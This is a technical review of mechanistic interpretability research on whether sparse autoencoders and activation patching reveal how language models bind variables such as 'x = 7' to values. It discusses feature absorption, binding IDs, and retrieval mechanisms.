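The size of a dictionary affects which features it contains. The one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied in 2023 is now mainly of historical interest, but it provided the first clear examples with letters and mathematics. In their smallest dictionary, with 512 features, one feature was active on the token " P" in every context. In larger dictionaries it split into many P features, each for a different context, which Bricken and colleagues call feature splitting. A feature for "the" in mathematical prose, which promoted words such as "denominator" and "theorem", split in the same way. In a dictionary of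 16,384 features, one version for machine learning promoted "dataset" and "classifier", and another for abstract algebra promoted "quotient" and "subgroup".

One of their splits separated letters from digits in base64, which encodes data as a string of apparently random letters, digits and symbols. The smallest dictionary had one base64 feature. The next one up, with 4,096 features, had three, including one mostly active on letters and another mostly active on digits. The researchers think the split comes from the tokeniser, which merges neighbouring digits into one token, so the token after a single digit is never another digit. Base64 contains no variables, so a feature can be active on letters and inactive on digits for reasons unrelated to variables.

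A "variable x" feature could be one of several features that a broader one has split into. The dictionary may contain separate features for x in school algebra, x in Python and x as a coordinate, with the labelling model giving the general name to the algebra feature. This is a modest error, since a researcher who finds the other features can group them all together.

Absorption is harder to notice. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found it while checking whether SAE features track the first letter of a word. In layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, one feature seemed to stand for "starts with S". It was active on most words that start with S but not on "short", although the model could spell the word and a linear probe classified it correctly. A feature that responds to variants of "short" was active instead. Its direction contained a small component of the probe's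 "starts with S" direction, and it was active about five times as strongly as the general feature usually is, so it supplied about as much of that direction as the general feature usually does.

The researchers then set features to zero one at a time, a procedure called ablation. For the word "short", removing the "short" feature reduced the model's ability to name the first letter far more than removing any other feature. When they first removed the "starts with S" component from the "short" feature, removing the rest of it had no significant effect, so the word-specific feature had absorbed the general one.

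The reason lies in the sparsity penalty. Let $s$ be a unit vector for "starts with S" and $w$ a perpendicular unit vector for the word "short", and suppose the activation to rebuild is $s+w$. With one feature for each, both at strength 1, the penalty is $2\lambda$. The SAE can also use a single feature with the direction

$$\frac{s+w}{\sqrt{2}}$$

at strength $\sqrt{2}$. The reconstruction is equally good, and the penalty drops to about $1.41\lambda$. Training therefore favours the single feature, with the general one kept for other words that start with S. Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect in an artificial example with four known features and an SAE with room for exactly four. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one occurred only together with another, the general feature went silent whenever the specific one was active. They found absorption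 in every language-model SAE they tested, several hundred in all, and the rate was higher in wider and sparser dictionaries.

The same conditions hold for variables. An x in algebra is almost always a variable, so "algebraic x" implies "variable", just as "short" implies "starts with S". Suppose the model has one direction for variables in general and another for the letter x. An SAE could learn an x feature that contains both directions, plus a variable feature that is active on k, m and t but not on x. A researcher who found the x feature would conclude that the model represents this letter separately, and one who found the variable feature would mistake it for a detector of less common letters. Both would miss the general direction that the model uses. Nobody has demonstrated absorption for this pair of features, but the experiments on first letters make it a serious possibility.

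Ma and colleagues give another reason to expect misleading features. In a simplified model, they treat an activation as the sum of a stable cue, such as a recurring word, and a part that varies over many dimensions. They prove that a sparsity penalty of fixed relative strength suppresses the varying part exponentially as the number of dimensions grows, while the cue is easier to keep. The proof assumes a dictionary that already contains all the right directions, so the penalty alone causes the suppression. If the part of an activation that marks a variable differs across letters and problems, an SAE may mostly keep the cue from the adjacent "=" instead.

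### A minimal-pair test

A minimal pair is two texts that differ in one respect. Comparing a feature's activation on "x + 3" and "7 + 3" tests whether it distinguishes variables from numbers. Two more comparisons test whether it responds to the letter x rather than to variables in general. One uses an x in ordinary prose, and the other uses the same algebra with x renamed k.

These texts are too short, because the plus sign in "x + 3" comes too late to affect the activations at the x. The algebra needs a lead-in, such as "Let x = 7 and y = 2. Now work out x + 3." The numerical version keeps the same first sentence and ends with "7 + 3". The renamed version is "Let k = 7 and y = 2. Now work out k + 3." The test also needs a version that ends with "y + 3", because it can't detect a feature for one bound variable without a second variable for comparison. The prose text can be "Mark the box with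 an x". The researcher reads the feature at the final x, 7, k or y, not at the definition.

| What the feature stands for | x in "x + 3" | 7 in "7 + 3" | k in "k + 3" | y in "y + 3" | x in prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The spelling "x" | On | Off | Off | Off | On |
| Any single letter | On | Off | On | On | On |
| Mathematical context | On | On | On | On | Off |
| A variable in general | On | Off | On | On | Off |
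| One bound variable (here the first that the text defines) | On | Off | On | Off | Off |

The prose text rules out the spelling feature and the single-letter feature. Renaming matters most for the last row, because a feature for one bound variable should still activate when that variable is renamed from x to k, and should stay inactive on y.

The three labels of feature 10283 imply different results here. If "variable x" is right, the feature should be active at the algebraic x but not at k or y. If the label with letters and numbers is right, it should be active at all three letters and inactive at 7, but active again if the sum is "12 + 3". The label about mathematical or programming functions suggests it should be active throughout the algebra. A few prompts could rule out at least two of the labels.

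Splitting and absorption add patterns that aren't in the table. A feature that is active only on the algebraic x could be a split spelling feature, or it could be an x feature that has absorbed the general variable direction. If a feature is active on k and y but not on x, absorption is the most likely explanation. One can check this by training a linear probe for variables on letters other than x, then testing whether the x feature contains the probe's direction and whether ablating the feature stops having an effect once that component is removed. Chanin and colleagues ran the same test on "short".

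A real test would also need many letters, numbers and sentence patterns, plus a rule for calling a feature on or off. Ma and colleagues use thresholds that are a reasonable starting point. They count a feature as active on a counterexample if its activation exceeds half its maximum on the original texts, and as silent if it stays below 5% of that maximum. Their results also suggest that the table is only a first check. They took 248 features that still seemed to track reasoning after a test in which they inserted suggestive words into other texts, and had a language model write counterexamples. For every feature, the model found texts without reasoning that activated it and paraphrased reasoning that left it silent. Some of the features responded to phrases such as "We are given". A feature that passes as "variable in general" should be tested the same way, for example with algebra written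 out in words.

In *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (2025), models expressed word problems as formulas with letters in place of numbers. Accuracy fell by only about three percentage points when the letters were in reverse order, and by about another two when they were random. A feature that is active for x but not for k therefore can't fully explain how a model handles variables, unless the model has a similar feature for every letter.

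Activations show only when a feature is active, even if they fit the expected pattern perfectly, and *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) argues that a causal claim requires an intervention. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) adds that the feature with the strongest activation signal need not have the largest effect when researchers change it. If a feature represents variables in general, setting it to zero at the variable should make the model worse at "x + 3" and "k + 3" without affecting "7 + 3". To test a feature that marks one bound variable, researchers could set x = 7 and y = 2, then turn on x's feature and turn off y's at the y in "y + 3". If the model uses the feature to look up values, its answer should change from 5 to 10.

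The effect of an ablation also depends on the layer. In Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found that ablations at a word had little effect after layer 17, because attention had already moved information about the word's first letter to the end of the prompt. Ablating feature 10283 in layer 21 could have little effect for a similar reason, even if the model had relied on related information in earlier layers.

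No published study appears to have used SAE features to contrast variables with numbers in algebra text and then tested those features causally. The closest is *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026), which compares SAE features with probes on five model-SAE pairs, makes controlled edits to the source text, and intervenes on the models as they generate. However, it studies program code and tests distinctions between eleven roles a variable can play in a program, not between variables and numbers.

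## Tests of whether sparse autoencoders recover bindings

Features in public dictionaries are hard to check because nobody knows how the underlying models store variables. Some researchers have therefore tested SAEs on activations whose contents they know in advance. These tests use invented facts, fixed-form English sentences and strings in artificial languages. None uses letters with numerical values, so the results apply to "a = 7" only by analogy.

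### An address that a probe can read and an SAE breaks up

*Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* (ICML 2026) examines a small transformer that retrieves facts such as "Alice lives in Paris". *Investigating Relational Composition*, by one of the same researchers, describes the set-up in more detail. The model had two attention layers with two heads each and no MLPs. Each prompt contained five to eight facts, then a query that named a relation and an entity ("lives in", "Alice"), and the model had to supply the missing entity ("Paris"). The query put the relation first so that the model couldn't answer by continuing a string from earlier in the prompt. The trained model answered every test prompt correctly. In the running example, Paris corresponds to the number 7, and "Alice, lives in" corresponds to a variable with a two-part name, such as "a in problem 2".

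At the comma after each fact, one head in the first layer writes an address (Alice, lives in) and the other head writes the payload (Paris). At the end of the prompt, heads in the second layer compare the query with every address and copy the payload from the comma that matches. This is close to the copied-name scheme from the theoretical literature, except that the name and the content meet at the comma. A linear probe on the address head's output picked the right address out of 1,000 with 100% accuracy. The address also turned out to be a simple sum,

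$$\text{address}(e,r)\approx\mu+u_e+v_r,$$

where $\mu$ is a shared mean, $u_e$ is a vector for the entity and $v_r$ is a vector for the relation. The sum explained 99.8% of the variance between addresses.

The researchers tested whether the model uses the address by copying the one that matched the query onto the comma of a different fact. The model's prediction was then uncertain between the two payloads, as expected when two commas match the query. When the researchers also corrupted the original address, the prediction switched firmly to the other fact's payload.

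They then trained SAEs with 1,024 features on the same model, using the BatchTopK design, which fixes the average number of active features per token (eight here) but lets the number vary between tokens. The reconstructions captured more than 99% of the variance, and the model still solved the task perfectly when it ran on them. For each entity, relation or address, the researchers found the single feature that best identified it, as measured by the F1 score, which combines precision (how often the feature is right when active) and recall (the share of relevant cases it catches). In the residual stream after the first layer, the average F1 score was 0.958 for payloads but only 0.195 for full addresses, although a probe at the same point recovered the address perfectly.

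### How all of this can be true at once

Suppose that every entity and relation has its own unit vector, that all these vectors are perpendicular, and that $\mu$ is zero. At the comma after Alice's fact, the address is $h=u_{\text{Alice}}+v_{\text{lives in}}$. A probe can score every possible address by adding two dot products:

$$\text{score}(e,r)=u_e\cdot h+v_r\cdot h.$$

The right address scores 2, an address that shares only its entity or only its relation scores 1, and all others score 0. The probe picks the highest-scoring address, so it is always right, even though no direction in the model is specific to that address.

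An SAE can reconstruct $h$ accurately from one feature that points along the sum of its parts, from two features that match the parts, or from several that each contribute some of both. Later layers receive only the total, so which features the SAE uses makes no difference to the model's answers. Small reconstruction errors also have little effect, because the right comma's attention score exceeded the highest score for a wrong comma by more than 100 on average.

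A high F1 score for the address is a different matter, since it requires one feature that is active at this address and inactive at the other 999. Even an SAE that found exactly the parts the model uses would fail this test. The counts suggest 100 entities and 10 relations, in which case a perfect "Alice" feature would be active at ten addresses. For the address (Alice, lives in), its recall is 1 and its precision is 0.1, which gives

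$$F_1=\frac{2\times 0.1\times 1}{0.1+1}\approx 0.18.$$

The measured 0.195 is therefore about what a perfect dictionary of parts would get, so it is weak evidence of failure. The scores for the parts are stronger evidence. On the address head's own output, they averaged 0.585 for entities and 0.778 for relations, so the SAE didn't cleanly isolate the parts either.

Some of this may be due to the SAE's design rather than to anything special about bindings. The SAE can use eight active features to represent a sum of two parts, so it can spread each part over several features without exceeding its limit. Using BatchTopK may also have hurt recovery. On one of Korznikov and colleagues' artificial datasets, BatchTopK recovered 3 of 3,200 known features, while the plain top-K design recovered 99.9%. In a harder setting, they also found that SAEs recover almost only the most frequent features. This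 fits the better score for relations, which are more common than entities if there are only ten relations, but the payloads scored well without being common.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* points to the encoder instead. An SAE computes its features in one fixed step, whereas older sparse coding methods search for the best combination of features for each activation separately. If that is the problem here, the dictionary could contain the right directions while the encoder activates the wrong ones.

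### Building the features from known roles

Zhang and McCoy worked in the opposite direction, starting from the role-filler structure and building SAE features out of it. Their 29,645 sentences all had the form "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations as possible subjects and objects and five possible verbs. They tested three embedding models, which turn a whole sentence into one vector, and three language models, from which they took the final-layer activation at the full stop.

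For each model, they fitted a tensor product to these vectors. From the fit, they calculated one SAE feature for each pair, such as "actor as subject":

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(f_{\text{actor}}^{\top}\,\hat T\,u_{\text{subject}}\right).$$

Here $\hat T$ is the tensor product recovered from the activation, $u_{\text{subject}}$ extracts the filler of the subject role, and the product with $f_{\text{actor}}$ measures how closely that filler matches the vector for "actor". This gives 77 features for subjects, 77 for objects and 5 for verbs. They compared these 159 features with ordinary top-k SAEs they trained on the same vectors. They scored each feature by the probability that it is more active on a random sentence with the right role-filler pair than on a random sentence without it, so chance is 50%.

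| Model | Fit of the tensor product (R²) | Quality, top-k SAE | Quality, constructed SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT (embedding) | 0.94 | 72.5% | 99.8% |
| EmbeddingGemma (embedding) | 0.92 | 92.6% | >99.9% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B (embedding) | 0.90 | 80.8% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3-8B (language) | 0.71 | 94.1% | 94.9% |
| OLMo-2-13B (language) | 0.64 | 94.0% | 99.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B (language) | 0.74 | 97.9% | 99.9% |

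The large gap for ModernBERT doesn't mean that any binding is missing, because the score averages over every feature in the SAE. The top-k SAE had 1,024 features for 159 pairs, and a feature that is never active scores 50%. An SAE with 159 perfect features and 865 dead ones would score only 58%, which is lower than ModernBERT's 72.5%.

A high quality score is also weak evidence that a feature represents a role. A feature that responds to "actor" in either role would score 99.4% as a detector of "actor as subject", because it makes mistakes only when the actor is the object, which is about one in 77 of the sentences where the actor is not the subject. The probes that Zhang and McCoy built from the same fits are a better test, because a probe that ignored roles would have to guess between the two occupations and would be right only about half the time. For Qwen3-8B, the probes named the subject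 correctly 99.7% of the time and the object 98.3% of the time.

The fit alone doesn't distinguish a tensor product from a separate vector for every pair, because with 82 words and at least 128 entries in each filler vector, the formula can give each pair any vector. As in the earlier test with "scientist", Zhang and McCoy also withheld some pairs from the fit, leaving out seven nouns as subjects and seven others as objects. When they predicted the vectors for sentences with those pairs, the average R² was 0.95, compared with 0.97 for pairs included in the fit. They report this only for the embedding models, so the question remains open for the three language models.

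A similar test used small recurrent networks that copy or reverse sequences of six numbers, where each pair links a number to a position. When a network's internal state was replaced with the prediction for a sequence containing a withheld pair, the output was still correct 94% of the time on average, ranging from 82% to 100% across the six networks. This is the study's closest case to a variable holding a number.

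Zhang and McCoy chose the roles themselves and used sentences that all had the same structure, because they wanted to study how models arrange information whose content is already known. Their results show that SAE features can express bindings, but not that ordinary SAE training would discover them. To do the same for algebra, a researcher would have to assume that "value of a" is a role the model uses, then test that assumption against alternatives such as "first number in the text".

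Zhang and McCoy used a patching experiment to test how the fitted vectors affect the model's output. In a prompt such as "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the", the model should answer "actor". Standard patching takes an activation from a second run with "linguist" in place of "actor". Zhang and McCoy instead used the fit to calculate the difference between "linguist as subject" and "actor as subject", then applied that difference. The effects of the two methods across layers and token positions had correlations of at least 0.9998 in all three language models.

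However, patches worked mainly at the subject in early layers and at the last token in late layers, which are the least informative places to patch. The match shows that the formula predicts how activations change when the subject changes, but it is weaker evidence about the bound representation at the full stop, where the SAE tests took place.

### The same feature under two scores

The study of addresses reaches a pessimistic conclusion about SAEs and the study of sentences a fairly optimistic one, but much of the disagreement comes from how they score features. The perfect "Alice" feature gets an F1 of 0.18 for the address (Alice, lives in). By Zhang and McCoy's quality score, the same feature would get 99.5%, because only nine of the other 999 addresses contain Alice. F1 penalises the feature for representing a reusable part of the address, while the quality score barely penalises it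 for omitting the other part. Neither score rewards finding a few clean parts that together identify an address, which is what a researcher would hope to find in a model that uses additive addresses.

Both studies also assume that a binding will show up in which features are active. *Order by Scale* describes a small transformer that represents order by adding vectors with different weights. With 7 = (2, 1) and 3 = (1, 3), a model could write "7 then 3" as

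$$2(2,1)+(1,3)=(5,5)$$

and "3 then 7" as

$$(2,1)+2(1,3)=(4,7).$$

An SAE could represent both orders of a pair of inputs with the same two features, varying only their strengths. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* describes SAEs trained on a model that handles such pairs. The strength of one feature had a correlation of 0.807 with how much more the model attended to the first input than to the second. Scaling this feature made the model swap the order of 49.8% of all outputs, and 77.8% of outputs where the feature was active. So an SAE can capture a relation in a form that the model uses, but recording only whether the feature is on or off would miss it.

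### Features with no effect on the model

The opposite error is also possible, where an SAE isolates a meaningful quantity but changing the feature does nothing. Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, trained two-layer transformers on strings from artificial grammars. One grammar produces arithmetic-like expressions in prefix notation, which puts each operator before its arguments, so (3 + 7) × 2 becomes "× + 3 7 2". The digits are real, but the operators are arbitrary symbols. The model only has to produce complete expressions and never calculates their values.

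To do so, it helps to keep count of how many expressions are still missing. The count $c$ starts at 1, and a symbol that takes $n$ arguments changes it to

$$c\leftarrow c+n-1.$$

In "× + 3 7 2", the count goes from 1 to 2, 3, 2, 1 and finally 0, when the expression is complete. This count is a variable in the sense of *The Algebraic Mind* because the same rule updates it whatever the digits are. Menon and colleagues found an SAE feature that is active exactly when the count is 1. Its correlation with that description was 0.972, which most people who label features would consider high.

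They then fixed the feature at its maximum, at zero or at minus its maximum while the model completed unfinished expressions. In four examples that needed one, two, four and eight more expressions, the model produced the right number every time. Features for parts of speech in a simplified English grammar also had no visible effect. The model might still use the count, since other features may hold a second copy of it. Either way, a label such as "one expression missing" would have misdescribed what the feature does.

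The results also depended heavily on training settings. When the arithmetic model ran on reconstructions from top-k SAEs, the share of valid expressions ranged from 0% to 99.9%, depending mainly on how the researchers normalised the vectors. Menon and colleagues also cite *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024), which found that SAEs trained on text for one task learned meaningful directions, while those trained on general text did about as well as SAEs with frozen random directions. An SAE trained on algebra might therefore be a better place to look for bindings than one trained on general text.

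Menon and colleagues tried to fix this by adding a term to the SAE's training loss. The term blends the features of two tokens and penalises the SAE unless the model's output becomes the same blend of the two original outputs. In the English grammar, this produced features that worked as expected. For example, turning up the adjective feature made nouns more common in the output, since only a noun can follow an adjective in that grammar. In the arithmetic grammar, it produced no such features. The researchers think the loss favours information that MLPs use, whereas counting relies on attention. If they are right, the added term is poorly suited to variables, because a transformer must also use attention to look up a variable's value at an earlier token.

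### How many features "x = 7" would need

A sparse autoencoder would need 26,000 features to represent every pair of 26 letters and 1,000 values, but only 1,026 to represent the letters and values separately. If variable names can have one or two letters, the totals are 702,000 and 1,702. A large enough dictionary could hold all the pairs, but most would be very rare. With single-letter names and all pairs equally common, the letter x would appear in one of every 26 assignments and "x = 7" in one of every 26,000.

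The sparsity requirement still favours features for pairs, for the same reason it leads to absorption. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of an SAE that learns "red triangle" instead of "red" and "triangle" because the two often occur together. In ordinary code and mathematics, "i = 0" is far more common than "q = 847". A dictionary could easily contain a feature for the common pair and none for the rare one, even if the model binds both in the same way.

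If one vector is the sum of separate features for "a", "b", "7" and "3", it is the same for "a = 7, b = 3" and "a = 3, b = 7". The model that retrieved facts avoided this by using a different comma for each fact. In a model that worked this way, the features "belongs to a" and "7" would be active together at one token, and a researcher would have to read the binding from the combination. If the model instead uses a tensor product to put all the bindings in one vector, an ordinary SAE needs a feature for each pair, because its decoder can only add features. *PolySAE* proposes a decoder with polynomial terms for interactions between features, so in principle it could represent the pair of "a" and "7" without a separate feature for it.

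*Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) anticipated much of this. It warned that composition could produce several features for what looks like one concept, such as "actor as subject" and "actor as object", and could also leave "dark matter", relational information that never appears as a clean feature. *Investigating Relational Composition* describes its result as a small example of this concern and not a full case of dark matter. That seems right, because even a perfect set of parts would have scored low.

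Failing to find an "x = 7" feature is only weak evidence that a model does not bind 7 to x. The model may build the pair from parts, encode it in the strength of a feature, or store it at a different token, or the pair may have been too rare in the SAE's training text for the SAE to learn it. The absence is evidence against the model having a dedicated direction for "x = 7" at the layer and token tested, but only if the pair is common in the SAE's training text and the SAE has recovered other features that are about as common. Finding the feature would be more informative, but researchers would still have to change it and check whether the model gives a different value for x.

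## Swapping bindings inside pretrained models

Several research teams have changed bindings inside pretrained language models and checked which value the models give. Most of their prompts link people to countries or objects to boxes. Only one of the main studies, on arithmetic, assigned numbers to letters, so most of this evidence applies to assignments like "a = 7, b = 3" by analogy.

### Binding IDs

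The idea of a binding ID comes from Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* Their main prompts contain a sentence such as "Alice lives in the capital city of France" and a matching one about Bob and Thailand, then ask which city one of them lives in. To answer for Bob, the model has to connect him to Thailand and then recall Bangkok. They propose that it marks both members of a pair with a shared tag, the binding ID, which doesn't depend on who or what is in the pair. In their formula, the activations at the name $e$ and the attribute $v$ of pair number $k$ are

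$$Z_{\text{name}}=f_E(e)+b_E(k),\qquad Z_{\text{attribute}}=f_A(v)+b_A(k).$$

The $f$ vectors represent the content (Alice, France) and the $b$ vectors represent the ID. The two $b$ vectors of a pair need not be equal, as long as later layers treat them as a match.

Feng and Steinhardt derive two predictions from this account and test both on Meta's 2023 model LLaMA-30B. The first is *factorizability*: everything the model uses about an attribute is at that attribute's own token. To test this, they ran a second prompt with different people and countries, and copied the activations at its first country onto the first country of the original prompt. They froze the activations for the rest of the original text so that the change couldn't spread. When asked about Alice, the model favoured the capital of the new country, while its answer about Bob stayed the same.

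The model answered the question about Alice correctly, which suggests that it uses shared tags, at least when there are only two pairs. If it relied on copied names, it should have failed, because the imported activations would contain a different person's name.

The second prediction, *position independence*, is that the model looks up attributes by ID rather than by token position. LLaMA models add position information inside each attention layer, so a researcher can change an activation's apparent position without altering its content. Feng and Steinhardt gradually shifted the positions of the two names until they had swapped, then did the same with the countries. If binding depended on position, the answers would have switched. Moving the names hardly changed the answers, while moving the countries made them drift gradually towards whichever country came later, regardless of whom the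 question was about. Feng and Steinhardt treat this drift as a bias and subtract each country's median log-probability before scoring, so their reported accuracies exclude it.

### Exchanging the IDs

The running example can illustrate the exchange, although Feng and Steinhardt did not use letters and numbers. Take 7 = (2, 1) and 3 = (1, 3) as before, and add a third entry for the ID, which is 1 for the first pair and −1 for the second. In "Let a = 7 and b = 3", the vector at the 7 is then (2, 1, 1) and the vector at the 3 is (1, 3, −1). The difference between the two IDs is

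$$\Delta=b_A(2)-b_A(1)=(0,0,-2).$$

The researcher adds $\Delta$ to the vector at the 7 and subtracts it from the vector at the 3:

$$(2,1,1)+\Delta=(2,1,-1),\qquad (1,3,-1)-\Delta=(1,3,1).$$

Both numbers are still in place, but each now has the other's ID. The letter a still has the ID of the first pair, so when the prompt asks for a, the model searches with (0, 0, 1), which scores −1 at the 7 and 1 at the 3. It should therefore answer 3 for a, and 7 for b. If the prompt asks for a − b, the answer should change from 4 to −4. Swapping the letters' IDs too would make the pairs match again and restore the original answers.

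In a real model, researchers can't read off the ID vectors, so Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference from 500 samples. They averaged the activations at the second country and subtracted the average at the first. The particular countries average out, and what remains depends only on which pair the country belongs to. They then ran the exchange on prompts with two people:

| IDs exchanged on | Accuracy, first person | Accuracy, second person |
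|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99% | 100% |
| Countries | 0% | 3% |
| Names | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Accuracy here is how often the model prefers the originally correct capital to the other one. A model that had only lost the bindings would score about 50%, so scores near zero mean the model reversed its answers. Random vectors of the same length did not cause this reversal.

Swapping bindings also changes answers that require a further step of reasoning. One harder task includes statements such as "The person living in Paris likes tan" and asks for a person's favourite colour. LLaMA-65B was right 73% of the time for the first person and 79% for the second. Swapping the IDs on either the names or the countries reduced accuracy to between 24% and 28%, roughly what a full reversal would produce. In algebra, the equivalent would be a swap that changes the answer to 2a + 1 as well as to "What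 is a?".

### Where the IDs work and where they don't

Feng and Steinhardt found the same mechanism in the larger LLaMA and Pythia models, and the exchange worked better as models got bigger. The IDs also transferred between tasks. In capital-city prompts with three pairs, they replaced the IDs with ones estimated from other prompts. Accuracy was 88% with IDs from the same task, 80% with IDs from sentences about people and fruit, 71% with IDs from coloured shapes, and 47% with IDs from short biographies, where chance is 33%. These results suggest that the model's way of marking pairs isn't specific to people and places.

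Vectors between the estimated IDs, or beyond them, often worked as IDs too. But when two pairs had IDs that were too close together, the model's answers were no better than chance. If IDs are points in a continuous space, neighbouring pairs in a long list may get IDs too similar for the model to distinguish.

Feng and Steinhardt also found an exception in Tulu-13B, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. In a multiple-choice task, the prompt defined lettered options, such as "C: Negative" and "A: Positive", before showing a film review. This format looks more like "a = 7" than a sentence about Alice and France does. They took activations from a second prompt in which the two letters had changed places. Copying only the activations at the end of each option ("ative" and the space after it) switched nearly all the answers. If the model relied on binding IDs, the answers would not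 have changed, because "Negative" came first in both prompts and would have the same ID. The activations at the option must therefore contain the letter as well, which Feng and Steinhardt call *direct binding*. It resembles the copied-name scheme. This is one model on one task, but it means that researchers can't assume a model handles "a = 7" with the IDs it uses for people and countries.

### An ID that counts

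Averaging over prompts can recover an ID only if the second pair gets the same ID in every prompt, whatever its content. This suggests that the ID is the pair's position in an order. In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) looked for this order directly. Their prompts list seven objects and their boxes ("The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M", and so on), then ask what one box contains. The boxes are named with letters, like variables, but they contain objects rather than numbers.

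Dai and colleagues recorded Llama-2-7B's activations at the box letter in the question, then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these activations vary most. In the middle layers, one direction arranged the boxes from first to last, regardless of their letters. They then moved the activation for the first box along this direction in equal steps. In one example, the model's answer changed from coffee to the second object after one step and to the third after two. The third step gave the third object again, and the next three gave the fifth, sixth and seventh, skipping the fourth. They attribute the repeat to each place in the order occupying a range along the direction rather than a single point. The method had similar effects in Llama-3-8B, Qwen1.5-7B, Pythia-6.9B and a version of Llama tuned on code. In the running example, moving the activation at the a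 in the question by one step should produce the answer 3.

The direction encodes an item's place in the list rather than its token position. The researchers put filler of varying length in front of the list, which shifts every token in the list but keeps the items in the same order. Position along the direction remained strongly correlated with the order of the items and had almost no correlation with the length of the filler.

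Another control weakens the case that the direction represents binding. Dai and colleagues rewrote the sentences so that they mentioned an apple and Box E without placing one in the other. The order values of the objects and boxes matched almost as well as before. The model seems to number the objects and the boxes whether or not the text links them, and matching them by order would then give the right binding. A text such as "The values of a and b are, in reverse order, 3 and 7" could separate counting from binding, because matching by order gives a = 3, while the right answer is 7. Dai and colleagues' controls don't include a case like this. They also examined only the activations in the question, so their results don't show how the model produces the count while it reads the list.

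*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) describes how a model can use such a count to retrieve content. The model stores one copy of the order mark beside the content as an address and carries another copy to the token where the content is needed as a pointer. Attention then matches the two. In the paper's stories, the mark encodes whether a character or object is the first or second of its type, regardless of the word that names it.

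A single count isn't enough when each item has several attributes. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, used longer texts in which, for example, each person has a birthplace and a current home. In Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, they found one direction for the order of the people and another for the order of the relations. When they moved a city's activation across the plane formed by these directions, the model's preference for that city was highest in the grid cell for the right person and relation. Disturbing activations within this plane sharply reduced accuracy, while disturbing them within a random plane had little or no effect.

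A model needs a two-part address for a text that sets a = 7 in one problem and a = 2 in the next, since "first variable, second problem" picks out a single value. Dai and colleagues did not test repeated names, though. In the small transformer that retrieved facts, each address was a sum of vectors for a particular name and a particular relation, whereas the addresses Dai and colleagues found mainly record when the text introduced the name and relation.

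### Fetching x in arithmetic

In *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata*, Davies, Nadeau and colleagues (2023) gave LLaMA-13B prompts that assign two-digit values to the letters x and y and then ask for a sum or a difference. They looked for the parts of the model that copy the value of x to the last token, before the model calculates anything.

They set two conditions for these parts. Suppose the prompt sets x = 52 and y = 30 and asks for x + y, which is 82.

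1. When the researchers patch in activations from a prompt with x = 25, the model should answer 55, as in that prompt.
2. When they patch in activations from a prompt with the original values that asks for x − y, the model should still answer 82 and not 22.

Parts that contain only the value of x should meet both conditions, while parts that contain the finished answer meet only the first.

To find them, Davies and colleagues gave each of the model's 1,640 attention heads and MLPs an adjustable weight $w$ between 0 and 1, and replaced its output at the last token with

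$$w\,v+(1-w)\,v_{\text{alt}},$$

where $v$ is the output in the current run and $v_{\text{alt}}$ is the output in the other prompt. Training adjusted the weights to meet both conditions while patching as few parts as possible. It selected nine attention heads, all in the middle layers, and one later MLP. On new prompts, patching these ten parts met the first condition 84% of the time and the second 82% of the time. When the researchers trained with the first condition alone, they got ten MLPs, mostly in late layers, that met the first condition 93% of the time and the second only 11% of the time. Those MLPs probably write the result of the calculation.

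The ten parts also worked for multiplication, which the training had not included, with scores of 84% and 91%. The model therefore seems to fetch the value of x in the same way regardless of the operation that follows. This is good evidence that it keeps the value apart from the operation, but weaker evidence that it represents x apart from the value, because the heads carry a value the model has already looked up. Neither condition exchanges the values of x and y, so if x always comes first, a head that copies the first number in the prompt would pass both. The test set also had only 90 examples, and a prediction counted as correct if its first digit was right.

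Davies and colleagues chose heads by the effect of patching them, which is safer than choosing them by what they attend to. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) gives an example of the risk, using people and cities in Pythia 1B, a small model that named the right city only 49% of the time. The five heads ranked highest by the paper's screen for binding gave nearly as much attention to the wrong city as to the right one. They mainly attended to the start of the text, where attention often goes when it serves no other purpose.

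### Twenty pairs instead of two

Feng and Steinhardt's lists had two or three pairs, and even with seven pairs, an account based only on order predicted models' answers less well. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, extended the lists to twenty groups of two or three items and found that order alone no longer explains what models retrieve. They distinguish three mechanisms:

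- The *positional* mechanism finds the answer by the group's place in the list.
- The *lexical* mechanism finds it by the word in the question, such as a name.
- The *reflexive* mechanism finds it with a pointer to the answer's own token.

On an ordinary prompt all three give the same answer, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues designed pairs of prompts that make them disagree. Their prompts were about people and drinks, among other things, but the design carries over to letters and numbers. The original prompt would be "a = 7, b = 3, c = 5, d = 9. What is d?" The second would be "b = 7, a = 5, c = 3, d = 9. What is a?" The researcher takes the last token's activation from the second run, just before the model fetches its answer, and patches it into the first run. In the second run, the question concerned the second pair, the letter a and the number 5. These now lead to different answers:

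| What the patched activation contains | Answer in the original prompt |
|---|---|
| The place "second pair" | 3 |
| The name "a" | 7 |
| A pointer to 5 | 5 |
| Nothing that later layers use | 9 |

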